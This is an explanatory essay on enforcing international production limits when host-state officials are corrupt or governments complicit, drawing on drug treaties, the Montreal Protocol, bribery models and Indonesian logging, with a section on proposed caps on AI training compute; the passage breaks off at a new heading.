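# Enforcing international production limits when host-state officials are corruptible or complicit

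## Production limits and the people who enforce them

A *production limit* is a cap or ban on making, growing or extracting something, applied where it is produced. Governments have agreed to such limits on opium, whales, crude oil and the gases that thin the ozone layer, and researchers now propose them for the computing used for artificial intelligence. Most of these agreements leave enforcement to the *host state*, the country where production takes place. Enforcement can fail because the host government doesn't want the limit kept or because its officials don't follow orders, and these two failures need different remedies.

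Limits on production usually come with limits on trade, possession and use. Article 4 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) requires governments to limit the production, manufacture, import, export, distribution, trade, use and possession of drugs to medical and scientific purposes. A farmer who grows too many poppies breaks a production limit, a smuggler who carries the opium over a border breaks a trade limit, and a person who buys and smokes it breaks the limits on possession and use. Agricultural officers enforce the production limit, customs officers the trade limit, and city police the limits on possession and use.

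The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting gases, defines production and consumption separately. In the text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), *production* is the amount made minus any destroyed by approved methods, and *consumption* is production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 60 therefore has a production of 100 tonnes and a consumption of 50. Calculating these figures doesn't require inspecting the refrigerators that use the gases. The original Article 2, also published by UNEP, capped both figures at 80 per cent of each party's 1986 level from July 1993. Producers could exceed their cap by 10 per cent of the 1986 level to supply developing countries or to take over another party's output.

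### Why negotiators act at the source

Opium shows the appeal of limiting production, because poppies grow in open fields that anyone can see and few countries export the legal crop. Once the opium leaves the field, it passes through many people, most of whom are hard to find. As Boister recounts in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, an introductory note to the treaty, a 1953 protocol provided for just seven national opium monopolies, and a later draft of the 1961 convention had a closed list of seven countries that could export.

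The 1953 protocol failed because the main opium-producing states did not back it, and the closed list was dropped over the objection that sovereign states are equal. The compromise let traditional exporters continue and required most newcomers to seek consent from a UN council. A small group of producers is easy to monitor, but its members can also organise easily, and India, Turkey, Pakistan and Burma led a bloc that fought to loosen the controls. They had a grievance, because controls on cultivation put an especially heavy burden on traditional producer countries in Asia, Latin America and Africa, according to the Transnational Institute's *The UN Drug Control Conventions*. Production limits tend to burden the same states that have to enforce them.

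A production limit also has to cover every source, or production will move to wherever enforcement is weaker, which is called *displacement*. The drafters of the early drug treaties saw this danger. *The international system of narcotics control*, a history from the UN drugs office (UNODC), records that a convention capping drug manufacture also covered states that had never joined it.

### The four links

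Drug treaties rest on what lawyers call the principle of indirect control. International bodies supervise governments, and governments deal with the farmers, manufacturers and traders. Most production limits work roughly this way, through a chain of four parties: a treaty body, a national government, a local official or inspector, and the producer. Legal opium farming illustrates well what each party knows, what each can do, and who pays whom.

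The treaty body here is the International Narcotics Control Board. A UN council elects its thirteen members for five-year terms. The General Assembly sets their pay and the UN pays the Board's costs, so no host state controls its funding. Members may not take any post that would compromise their impartiality. The Board relies mostly on information from governments, each of which sends a yearly estimate of the opium its country will produce and later a statistical return on what happened. If a government sends no estimate, the Board makes one, and if the Board disagrees with a government's estimate, it may publish its own figure.

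The Board has modest powers over states. It can demand explanations, publish a finding of breach and recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with the offender. Since a 1972 amendment, it can also deduct opium that leaked into the illicit market from the country's permitted total for a later year. It cannot send anyone to inspect fields without an invitation. An earlier draft would have allowed local inquiries and binding embargoes, and Boister attributes their removal to governments' sensitivity about sovereignty.

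Some treaty bodies inspect sites directly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares several international agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but cannot punish anyone, and passes its findings to the UN Security Council. The chemical weapons inspectorate can carry out a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the state concerned may not refuse it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

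A host government relies on its own agencies for information. It holds nearly all the enforcement power, since it writes the law, licenses growers, prosecutes offenders and seizes crops. If it permits opium farming, the Single Convention obliges it to run a national opium agency. The agency decides where poppies may grow, licenses the farmers, takes delivery of the entire crop and has a monopoly on wholesale and foreign trade in opium. Taxpayers fund the government, but opium sales also provide some of its money, and the agency that regulates the crop stands to earn more when farmers grow more of it.

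The government relies on a field officer to measure the plot, weigh the harvest and sign the record. No other public employee knows as much about a given field. The officer may have little formal power beyond that signature, but the agency's totals are sums of these records, and the Board's figures are sums of those totals. The treaty protects the pay and independence of the thirteen Board members but leaves the field officer's pay and independence to the host state, which may pay badly or late.

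The producer knows exactly how much he grew and where it went. He can comply, under-report, sell part of the crop outside official channels, offer the officer money, or produce at an *undeclared site*, a field, factory or data centre that the host state has not reported to the inspecting body. Smugglers may pay him more than the agency's official price. Because the limit keeps supply scarce, production above it earns extra profit. This profit is called the *rent*, and it funds bribes.

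Accurate figures reach the treaty body only if everyone who handles them passes them on unchanged, and some of those people can gain by altering them. In *collusion*, the inspected party secretly pays the inspector to misreport. One defence is a *backcheck*, an unannounced second measurement that tests whether the first inspector told the truth.

### Corruptible officials and complicit states

A *corruptible official* will permit or hide a breach for private gain, against the wishes of his or her own government. Suppose a farmer licensed to grow one hectare of poppies plants two. The officer measuring the field sees both, accepts a share of the profit and records only one. The government is a victim because it wanted the limit kept and the whole crop delivered to its agency.

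A *complicit state* is a government that orders, protects or knowingly tolerates a breach of the limits. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the production of such weapons, but secretly developed them until defectors exposed the programme. Nobody had to bribe an inspector, because the officials who kept the secret were doing their jobs.

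A host state can raise its officers' pay, move them between districts every year and send a second team to re-measure one field in ten. These measures may help against the officer with the two hectares, because somebody above him wants to know about the extra poppies and will act on the news. In the Soviet case, the second team would have answered to the same government that ran the programme. Better pay and closer supervision might even have made the secret safer, since contented and well-watched staff are less likely to defect.

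Pressure on governments has the reverse weakness. An embargo gives an unwilling government a reason to change its policy, but it also punishes a government that already wants to comply for what its officers did behind its back. The threat of an embargo may still push that government to supervise them better.

The Single Convention provides measures for dealing with both corrupt officials and complicit governments. The Board can recommend an embargo and, if the government agrees, technical or financial help, either alongside the pressure or in place of it. The two problems are hard to tell apart, because a bribed officer and a complicit ministry both lead to official returns that do not match the opium on the illicit market. The rule on deductions partly avoids this difficulty, since the Board may cut a later year's permitted crop without first deciding who was to blame.

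A rough way to tell whether a government is complicit or has been betrayed by its officers is to give it proof. A betrayed government will usually want to punish the officers, while a complicit one is more likely to dispute the evidence or go after whoever supplied it. Many real cases lie in between, such as when a minister shares in the bribes or a president avoids finding out. In both the Soviet and Iranian cases, the first warning came from outside official channels. Defectors revealed the Soviet programme, and an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, made Iran's secret nuclear work public in 2002. IAEA inspectors found the Iranian violation only after that.

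### Limits on AI computing

*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which were developed from graphics processors, and is often measured against one of them, Nvidia's H100. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings or groups of buildings that house computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks 99 of the biggest AI sites, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first. It has the computing power of almost 1.5 million H100s and draws about 1,250 megawatts.

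A *training run* is the process that turns data into a model. Chips go through a large body of text or other material and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). This equals the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the number of seconds. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A thousand of them running for a month therefore perform roughly 1,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 2.6×10⁶ operations, or about 10²⁴.

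A limit can cap the number of operations used in training, much as a whaling quota caps the number of whales caught. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². Some laws already contain such thresholds, but they use them to trigger duties rather than to cap training. Under the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, including operations used in later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

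Fixed compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations came out in February 2025, and it projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold. Algorithms also improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of verification methods treats training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

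Compute is easier to limit than the models themselves. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects. Large collections of chips are detectable, sellers can refuse to supply them, and anyone with access can count them. Very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list one maker of the most advanced lithography machines (ASML), one firm that fabricates almost all advanced logic chips (TSMC) and three producers of the necessary memory. The opium negotiators' argument also relied on few producers and visible sites.

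Only large sites are this visible. Analysts identify them from cooling equipment that they measure on satellite images, the method behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By the arithmetic above, a site a tenth that size could pass 10²⁴ operations in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten also find that between hundreds of thousands and millions of AI chips have no known owner.

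Inspectors can weigh an opium harvest, but if they arrive after a training run has finished, they must rely heavily on the inspected party's own records. The run leaves a computer file, an electricity bill and whatever logs the people running the chips chose to keep.

No treaty yet limits training runs. The table shows how the four links would probably look under such a treaty. The entries on pay are the least certain, because pay is still a design choice.

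| Link | Who it would be | What it knows | What it can do | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | A technical body that the member states set up | Declarations, satellite images, inspectors' reports | Report a breach, request an inspection | Member governments |
| National government | Regulators, police and intelligence agencies of the host state | Chip imports, building permits, power use | License, search, seize chips, cut the power | Taxpayers, AI companies among them |
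| Official or inspector | Staff with access to the data centre | Chip counts, logs, power readings | Certify the site or refuse to | The host state or the treaty body |
| Producer | The AI developer and the data-centre operator | What the chips actually ran | Comply, hide a run, split it between sites | Investors and customers |

The last row contains two kinds of company. A *data-centre operator* runs the building and often rents its computers to others, so the company training the model may be a tenant. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. An operator can monitor a tenant's power draw and network traffic, which would be useful to an inspector, but the operator's income comes from the tenant.

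Epoch AI counts more large AI data centres in the United States than in any other country, and Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead the agreement. Both countries would then run the treaty and host much of what it restricts, and a treaty body would have little leverage over either government if it decided to break the limit.

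## How a limit creates the money for bribes

A production limit raises the price of a good while the cost of making it stays roughly the same, and the gap between the two provides the rent that pays for bribes.

Suppose farmers grow a crop for $100 a kilo and, because they compete with one another, sell it for about $100. A treaty then cuts output by a fifth. How far the price rises depends on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is −0.5, the price rises by about 40 per cent, to $140, and each kilo grown above the limit earns a profit of $40. A field officer who overlooks 1,000 of these kilos creates $40,000 of extra profit. If he earns $5,000 a year, a bribe of a quarter of that profit equals two years' pay, and the farmer still keeps $30,000.

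### Tougher enforcement can raise the rent

The obvious response to breaches is to punish them harder. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked out what this does to a market like the one for drugs, where many suppliers compete and the police catch some of them. A supplier who is caught loses the goods and pays a penalty. Those who stay in business must charge enough to cover these losses on average, which gives a price of

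P = (c + A)(1 + v) + vF

Here c is the cost of making a unit, A is what the supplier spends hiding it, F is the penalty per unit, and v is the odds of capture (the chance of capture divided by the chance of escape).

Suppose that production and hiding together cost $100 a kilo, that the police catch one kilo in five, so that v is 0.25, and that the penalty is $100 a kilo. The price is then $150. If the government doubles the penalty and suppliers spend no more on hiding, the price rises to $175. A supplier who escapes now makes $75 a kilo instead of $50, while one who gets caught loses $300 instead of $200. Average profit is zero in both cases, so the heavier penalty does not make the trade more attractive to a supplier without protection. But it raises the most an official can charge for guaranteeing escape from $50 a kilo to $75, at least until officials sell so many guarantees that the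 price of the crop falls.

Becker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in words, though the equations do not include bribes. They write that suppliers who avoid detection make huge profits, which they can use to corrupt officials.

Enforcement can also increase the trade's total revenue. If suppliers' costs rise by 10 per cent and demand has an elasticity of −0.5, the price rises by 10 per cent, purchases fall by about 5 per cent, and buyers spend about 5 per cent more. In the example, 1,000 kilos at $150 brought in $150,000. After the penalty doubles, about 926 kilos at $175 bring in $162,000. With an elasticity of −2, buyers would take only 735 kilos and revenue would fall to about $129,000. Becker and colleagues put the typical estimate of elasticity for illegal drugs at about −0.5, though they call the evidence unreliable and expect users to respond more strongly over the long run.

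Consumption falls in every version of this example, so enforcement still partly works. It also changes who the producers are. During Prohibition in the United States, most legal makers of alcohol left the business, and firms better at evading or bribing the police took their place.

A tax would open the same gap between price and cost as a limit, but the treasury would collect the difference from everyone who paid the tax. Becker and colleagues argue that a tax can cut consumption by more than a ban when demand is inelastic, partly because the police need to pursue only evaders. Farmers would still be tempted to cheat, because one who hides a kilo from a $40 tax gains $40, just as he would by exceeding a quota.

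### From the fine to the bribe

By the time an inspector finds the extra crop, the producer has already spent the money to grow it and wants to avoid the penalty. The size of that penalty determines how much the inspector's silence is worth to him. The rent determines whether a breach is worth starting in the first place, and it also supplies the cash for the bribe.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, gave this bargain a simple form. Let f be the fine that follows an honest report. The offender gains from any bribe smaller than f, and an inspector who gets nothing for reporting gains from any bribe above zero. They settle somewhere between, at

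b = λf

where λ is the inspector's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. One way to read λ is as the chance that the inspector gets to name the price, take it or leave it. It would be lower where a producer could turn to a rival official or move to another jurisdiction.

If the chance of detection is p, the fine is f and the bribe is λf, someone considering an offence expects to pay pλf instead of the pf the law intended. The bribe acts as a smaller fine, paid to the official instead of the state. It still deters some people, but fewer than the full fine would. Becker and Stigler had already pointed out that bribery weakens deterrence in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge.

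Their own addition concerns innocent people. An inspector who can sell silence to the guilty can also threaten to *frame* someone, which means reporting an offence that never happened, and demand money not to do it. They call this *extortion*. An innocent person would pay the same λf to avoid the same fine. Let θ be the chance of facing such a threat, as a fraction of the chance that an offender gets caught. Then the innocent expect to pay θpλf. What keeps people honest is the difference between the cost of offending and the cost of behaving well, so an offence is worthwhile only if it brings in more than

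(1 − θ)pλf

Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with a fine of $10,000, an 11 per cent chance of detection, a λ of 0.7 and a θ of 0.3. With honest inspectors, the fine deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence. With corrupt ones, an offender who is caught pays a bribe of $7,000, so the expected bribe is $770. Innocent people face a 3.3 per cent chance of paying the same bribe, or $231 on average. The remaining deterrent is the difference, $539, which is less than half the original. The example assumes that possible gains are spread evenly between zero and $2,000, so the share of people deterred falls from 55 to 27 per cent.

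As long as offenders can pay, raising the fine can make the bribe as strong a deterrent as the original fine was meant to be, because doubling the fine f doubles the bribe b. In the example, however, the $10,000 fine already takes everything the offenders own.

### Paying inspectors to report

The government could instead pay inspectors for each violation they report, so that an inspector who takes a bribe gives up the reward. Polinsky and Shavell add this reward to the example. They also add a second layer of policing that catches 10 per cent of bribes and 6 per cent of framings and fines each guilty party $10,000. A reward of $8,000 would then end bribery. But framing becomes profitable at any reward above $638, so inspectors offered $8,000 would report the guilty honestly but also falsely accuse innocent people or demand money from them.

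The best policy in this version is to pay the $638 and tolerate bribery. Bribes continue at $7,546, but the deterrent rises back to $935 because people risk getting caught bribing and the offence itself is slightly more likely to be detected. With weaker inspectors (λ of 0.3) and fewer opportunities to frame people (θ of 0.1), the best reward is $9,600. Bribery stops, and inspectors extort $9,386 from each innocent person they can credibly threaten.

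Mishra and Mookherjee, in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, give the example of medieval tax farmers, who kept what they collected and extracted bribes by threatening to overstate people's incomes. How much an inspector can extort depends on the victim's chances on appeal. If an appeal costs L, the state refunds that cost to winners, and a fraction x of appeals succeed, the inspector can overcharge by up to L(1 − x)/x before the victim prefers to appeal. If an appeal costs $1,000, the overcharge can reach $1,000 when half of appeals succeed and $4,000 when only one in five does.

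Mishra and Mookherjee are more optimistic than Polinsky and Shavell because they assume the government can also change the fines. If it knows how much inspectors will extort, it can lower the official fine by that amount, so that offenders pay the intended penalty in total. If the problem is under-reporting, it can make fines rise more steeply with the size of the offence. The government must be able to predict its inspectors' corruption quite accurately, and the policy gets expensive when inspectors are too poor to pay the government in advance for what they will later collect.

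Backchecks could ease the dilemma. Polinsky and Shavell treat catching bribery and catching framing as separate tasks with separate costs, but a second team that re-measures a poppy field would detect a hectare the first inspector made up as easily as one he left out. If backchecks caught 30 per cent of each kind of false report, then by their formulas and with the same $10,000 fines, a reward of $4,000 would be enough to stop bribery, and framing would not pay until the reward passed about $4,290, so any reward between those figures would stop both.

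### What it takes to make an inspector bribe-proof

A good salary can partly replace a reward, because it gives an inspector something to lose. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) model a government, a possible offender and an inspector who sees what the offender does. They place their work in the research on collusion that began with Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986).

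In their set-up, an honest report costs the offender k. If the inspector files a false one, the government finds out with probability q, perhaps through a random recheck, a tip or an accounting discrepancy, and fires him. He then loses pay worth w. Lying therefore costs him qw on average, and he'll refuse any bribe smaller than that. The offender will pay anything up to k. A deal is possible whenever qw is less than k, and no deal is possible once

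w ≥ k/q

Suppose exposure would cost a producer $1 million and the government catches 10 per cent of false reports. An inspector whose job is worth $1 million to him loses $100,000 on average by lying, so any bribe between $100,000 and $1 million leaves both better off. To rule out such a bribe, the job would have to be worth $10 million to him. Ignoring interest, it would have to pay $250,000 a year more than he could earn elsewhere, for forty years.

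A smaller stake may be enough to prevent the breach itself. Suppose the breach would bring in $400,000. A producer who thinks ahead has no reason to start if the inspector's silence would cost more than that. Since the bribe must be at least qw, the inspector's stake needs to be only $4 million. Ortner and Chassang derive this lower figure (profit divided by q) for a case in which every offender makes the same profit. It leaves less margin for error, because a producer who misjudged and went ahead could still buy the inspector's silence.

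| Chance of catching a false report | Stake that rules out any bribe (k = $1 million) | Stake that makes the breach unprofitable (profit = $400,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 million | $8 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $4 million |
| 25% | $4 million | $1.6 million |
| 50% | $2 million | $0.8 million |

Doubling the chance of detection halves the stake for every inspector. With a hundred inspectors, raising that chance from 10 to 20 per cent would reduce the total from $1 billion to $500 million, and the savings would pay for many backchecks. Honest inspectors also lose nothing from better detection, while the government has to fund higher pay whether or not anyone would have cheated. Keeping inspectors' pay secret and varying it at random can sometimes lower the cost further.

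The producer can bear part of the stake. Under Polinsky and Shavell's conditions, with no reward for reporting, bribery stops when the combined penalties for the two parties reach f/q. In the invented case that total is $10 million, so if discovery of the bribe would cost the producer $6 million, it need cost the inspector only $4 million. This works only if the evidence of the producer's original offence survives until the government discovers the inspector's false report, and Ortner and Chassang assume that it doesn't.

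Becker and Stigler also considered getting the money from the enforcers themselves, who would post a bond and forfeit it for misconduct. This would spare taxpayers the expense, but few applicants for field inspector jobs have $10 million to deposit. An inspector's conscience can also reduce the stake he needs. If lying would trouble him as much as losing $300,000, the stake in the main example falls from $10 million to $7 million.

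Heavier penalties for the breach make bribery harder to deter, because they raise k. If exposure would cost an AI developer $1 billion, the developer could gain by offering an inspector any bribe up to that amount. To be deterred from taking the largest of these bribes, an inspector facing a 10 per cent chance of discovery would need to have $10 billion at stake, and even one certain to be discovered would need $1 billion. No plausible salary comes close, so a limit on training runs that relied on one well-paid person's report would be insecure.

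### When a modest increase backfires

Governments rarely multiply an inspector's pay or penalties by ten. They're more likely to raise them a little, and Mookherjee and Png (1995) found in *Corruptible Law Enforcers* that this can make things worse. In their model, an inspector monitors a factory's pollution and, unlike the inspector in Ortner and Chassang's model, has to work to discover it. Bardhan (1997) explains their reasoning step by step in *Corruption and Development*.

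The earlier invented numbers illustrate this if the inspector and the producer split the gains from their deal equally. When the inspector stands to lose $1 million and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, lying costs him $100,000 on average and saves the producer $1 million. They share a gain of $900,000, so the bribe is $550,000, of which $100,000 compensates the inspector for the risk and $450,000 is his profit. If the government doubles what he stands to lose, the risk costs him $200,000 on average, the gain to share shrinks to $800,000, and the bribe rises to $600,000. The deal still goes ahead at a higher price, and would do so after any increase that left his stake below $10 million.

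But his profit has fallen to $400,000, so he has less reason to look for breaches. Suppose he used to discover half of them and now discovers two fifths. A producer's expected bribe then falls from $275,000 to $240,000. A producer who stands to make $250,000 from a breach would have obeyed the limit under the old rules but will break it under the new ones.

A reward for reporting, by contrast, makes the inspector search harder. If the inspector in the original case could also collect $200,000 for an honest report, he would demand a bribe of $650,000, which would be worth $550,000 to him after allowing for the risk. Producers would then face a larger bribe more often. In Mookherjee and Png's model, a small reward therefore reduces pollution even though it raises the bribe, whereas a small penalty can increase both. Bardhan infers that inspectors' pay should depend mainly on the harm the regulator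 wants to prevent.

Mookherjee and Png consider bribery an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and conclude that society should wipe it out, which requires an increase large enough that no bribe is worthwhile. Burlando and Motta (2007), in *Self Reporting reduces corruption in law enforcement*, found that a government with little ability to detect and prosecute corruption may do better to tolerate it. This fits the k/q condition, since the necessary stake grows without limit as q approaches zero.

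Official statistics are a poor guide to whether a reform has worked. In the example, the inspector takes a bribe for every breach he discovers, so the government receives no reports. If it raised his stake past $10 million and he started reporting honestly, recorded breaches would jump while actual breaches would probably fall. Ortner and Chassang proved more generally that when the distribution of inspectors' pay changes, reports and offences can each rise or fall, in any combination. They also suggest that a scheme may look better in its first years than later, because producers need time to learn which inspectors take bribes.

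### Officials who are loyal to a complicit state

All of these models assume a government that wants the limit kept. In a complicit state, the same quantities still exist but no longer deter anyone.

The chance q depends on someone acting when a false report is discovered. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that the people who police bribery cannot be bribed. Auditors who work for a complicit government don't need to be bribed, because the government wants the false report to stand.

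Good pay can protect the secret, as in the Soviet weapons programme, because an inspector with $10 million to lose would now lose it by telling the truth. The producer's k also shrinks, because the courts won't punish a company the government is protecting, and if the state owns the company, a fine only moves money from one public account to another.

The formula would apply again if an international body employed the inspector and could dismiss him and run backchecks without the host's staff. But k would be much larger, because it would be whatever the state would lose through sanctions or abandoned plans if it were exposed. A government can also pressure an inspector in ways that a farmer with an extra hectare can't, for example by threatening relatives who live in the country.

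A host state that starts out as the victim of its inspectors may also become their accomplice. Bardhan objects to the assumption that all states prey on their citizens, and argues that some African states became predatory because they were weak. They could not enforce their own laws, people stopped respecting them, and officials turned to stealing. If a host state changes in this way, a pay scheme designed for when it was the victim would still be running.

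## Timber and narcotics: officials who compete to sell permission

A producer who can choose among several corruptible officials will go to the one who asks for the smallest bribe. The best measurements of how this affects output come from Indonesia, which created more than a hundred new district governments in its forests during the 2000s while a satellite recorded the logging.

### Indonesia's district heads

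Until 1998 President Suharto's government ran Indonesia's forests from Jakarta and gave most of the logging rights to a few conglomerates close to the regime. Laws that took effect in 2001 put the local forest offices under the heads of districts. The district office was supposed to post an employee at the gate of every logging concession and the entrance of every sawmill, and logs could not legally be moved without its permit. The central government still negotiated how much each district could cut and banned logging in national parks and watershed forests. Anyone who wanted to cut more needed the district's help, and many got it. By one estimate, 60 to 80 per cent of Indonesian timber involved some illegality.

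*The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics* (Burgess, Hansen and colleagues, 2012) models the district head as a seller of permits. It costs a logging firm c to extract a cubic metre of wood, which sells for p. The firm can work in any district but needs a permit from the one it chooses. Many firms want permits, so they bid the bribe up to their whole margin, p − c.

The district head decides how much wood, q, to allow. Each extra permit brings in another bribe, but it also puts more wood on the provincial market, which lowers the price and so the bribe on every permit. If he goes over the legal quota, there is a chance φ that somebody detects it, and he then loses r, everything he would have made from staying in office. He therefore chooses q to make

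(p − c)q − φr

as large as possible. When n identical districts in a province all do this, the price settles where

(p − c)/p = 1/(nε) + φ′r/p

The left side is the bribe as a share of the price of wood. On the right, ε is the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number, and 1/(nε) is the district head's power over the price. A lone district head can keep wood scarce and permits expensive, but one among many can't, because firms he turns away will buy permits in a neighbouring district. In the last term, φ′ is how much one more cubic metre adds to the chance of detection, so φ′r is the expected cost of selling permission for it.

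Burgess and colleagues estimate that the price elasticity of demand for wood is about 2.3. If the risk of detection is negligible, a province's only district head would charge a bribe equal to 43 per cent of the price of the wood. With 5.5 districts to a province, the average in 2001, the bribe falls to 8 per cent, and with eleven it falls to 4. Wood gets cheaper as the bribe shrinks, so buyers take more of it. This is Cournot competition, in which sellers compete over quantities, and it increases felling whether or not officials fear getting caught.

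### What the satellite recorded

Official figures leave out most illegal logging, so Burgess and colleagues used images from MODIS, a satellite sensor that passes over the same spot every day or two and so has a good chance of a cloud-free view. They divided Indonesia into 34.6 million squares, each 250 metres wide, and trained an algorithm on sharper images in which experts had marked the clearings. By this measure, the country lost about 49,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2008, roughly twice the area of Vermont. The real damage was greater, because the sensor often misses the removal of single trees when the canopy is left standing.

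Over the same years, the number of districts on the main forest islands grew from 189 to 312. Large and ethnically divided districts were more likely to split, but the timing was closer to random because a split needed the agreement of several local and provincial bodies and then a special act of parliament. A national moratorium also delayed the whole process for about three years. The researchers compared each province with itself over time and with other provinces on the same island in the same year.

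Each additional district raised a province's deforestation rate by 3.85 per cent immediately and by 8.2 per cent after three years. Local wood prices fell by 3.3 per cent over the three years. This fall is important evidence against the alternative explanation that a timber boom increased both logging and the demand for new districts, because a boom would have raised prices.

The model also predicts the size of the effect. One more district should increase felling by a fraction 1/(n² − n/ε), or 3 to 4 per cent with the 2001 figures. That is very close to the immediate effect and a bit less than half of the three-year effect.

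The predicted bribe is harder to check. Fieldworkers in one district of Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, found that an illegal transport permit cost $22 a cubic metre, but officials required it for only a fifth of the wood, so the average was about $4 a cubic metre on wood worth $120 to $250. If firms paid a similar amount for permission to fell the trees, bribes came to between 2 and 6 per cent of the price. A second district openly charged a fee on illegal timber, equal to 8 to 16 per cent of the price. These are rough figures from two places, but they suggest that permission was cheap relative to the value of the wood.

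Burgess and colleagues found evidence against two other explanations. If the cause were a shortage of staff to patrol the forest in new districts, felling should jump at first and decline as the new office becomes established, and it should be worst in the part of the old district that gets the new government. The effect instead grew over time and was much the same in both parts. A province with more districts might also negotiate a larger legal quota from Jakarta, but that could not explain the increase in zones where all logging is illegal. The three-year effect there was 10.1 per cent, against 8.1 per cent where some logging is legal. Most of the increase in the illegal zones came from conservation forest, mainly national parks. The increase in watershed forest was smaller and could have been due to chance.

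Burgess and colleagues found no sign that deforestation was already speeding up before the splits. Some of the estimates of the immediate effect weaken when each province has its own trend, but the three-year estimates hold up. Logging also increased in neighbouring districts as soon as a split happened. They interpret this as a race in which officials who expect a new competitor to sell off the province's timber have a reason to sell theirs first.

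### Officials with more to lose

The term r in the pricing equation works like the inspector's stake, so a district head with more to lose should sell fewer permits. Indonesia offers a test because its districts receive a share of oil and gas revenue under a fixed formula, and the amount varies with world prices. Burgess and colleagues found that there was less logging in the short run where this revenue rose.

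Over half of that effect then disappeared. There is some evidence that the extra money drew in new political coalitions that were more eager to profit from office. This is a problem for any plan to keep officials honest by paying them well, since a valuable post also attracts people who want to exploit it.

Elections also change what an official has to lose. *Political Economy and Conservation* (Olken, 2023) describes later research on Indonesian forest fires, which people often set to clear land. The area burned was 66 per cent larger in the year after a district election than in the election year. District heads seem to enforce the rules when voters are paying attention. The pattern was clear in forests open to production but not in protected ones.

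National governments still make a large difference when they want to. The same lecture compares land on either side of Brazil's Amazon border, where soil and climate are nearly identical. Brazil raised its fines and tightened enforcement from 2005, and Olken concludes that deforestation there is highly sensitive to Brazilian policy.

### When every official on the road must agree

Dividing power among more officials can make bribery cheaper when a firm needs permission from only one of them, as it did in Indonesia's forests. If firms there had needed permission from every district along the road to the sawmill, more districts could have meant higher total bribes and less logging.

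Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, studied a road of this kind. Surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips from the Indonesian province of Aceh and saw more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station attendants. The number of checkpoints changed during the study for reasons that had little to do with trucking, so the researchers could test how the number of officials affected what each one charged. The results fit *double marginalisation*, in which each seller in a chain adds his own markup and ignores the harm to the other sellers' business.

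An invented example shows how the size of bribes and the number of trips depend on how officials share the power to approve them. Suppose truckers would make 100 trips a week without bribes, and each extra dollar in bribes per trip prevents one trip. A single officer who controls the road earns the most by charging $50, which leaves 50 trips. With four checkpoints that every truck must pass, each officer charges $20, so the total is $80 and only 20 trips go ahead. If four officials can each approve the whole trip, as the district heads could with timber, they compete for the truckers' business, the total bribe falls to $20 and 80 trips go ahead.

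| Number of officials | Bribe per trip if any one can approve it | Trips | Total bribe per trip if all must approve it | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50 | $50 | 50 |
| 2 | $33 | 67 | $67 | 33 |
| 4 | $20 | 80 | $80 | 20 |
| 9 | $10 | 90 | $90 | 10 |

So a regime that wants to limit production should require several officials to consent to each breach and should never let the producer pick which office to ask. But if the limit permits some output, every additional official who can block illegal production can also hold up legal production and demand money to let it through. The tolls in Aceh, for example, fell on drivers going about their regular business.

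Officials also have a motive to coordinate. In the example, four separate checkpoints collect a total of $1,600 a week, while a boss who set one price for the whole road would collect $2,500 and let through more than twice as many trucks. The separate checkpoints limit traffic only as long as the officials act independently, which they don't in a complicit state.

A signature also adds little if the signer relies on someone else's paperwork. Burgess and colleagues think that Indonesian loggers needed only one district's consent, despite all the checkpoints, because that district could issue a fake transport permit that officials further down the road would struggle to tell from a real one. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a developer needed a license for a training run from only one of twenty host states that all wanted the investment. Requiring approval from both the host's regulator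 and a treaty inspector would be safer, as long as the inspector took his own readings.

### Countries that compete for factories

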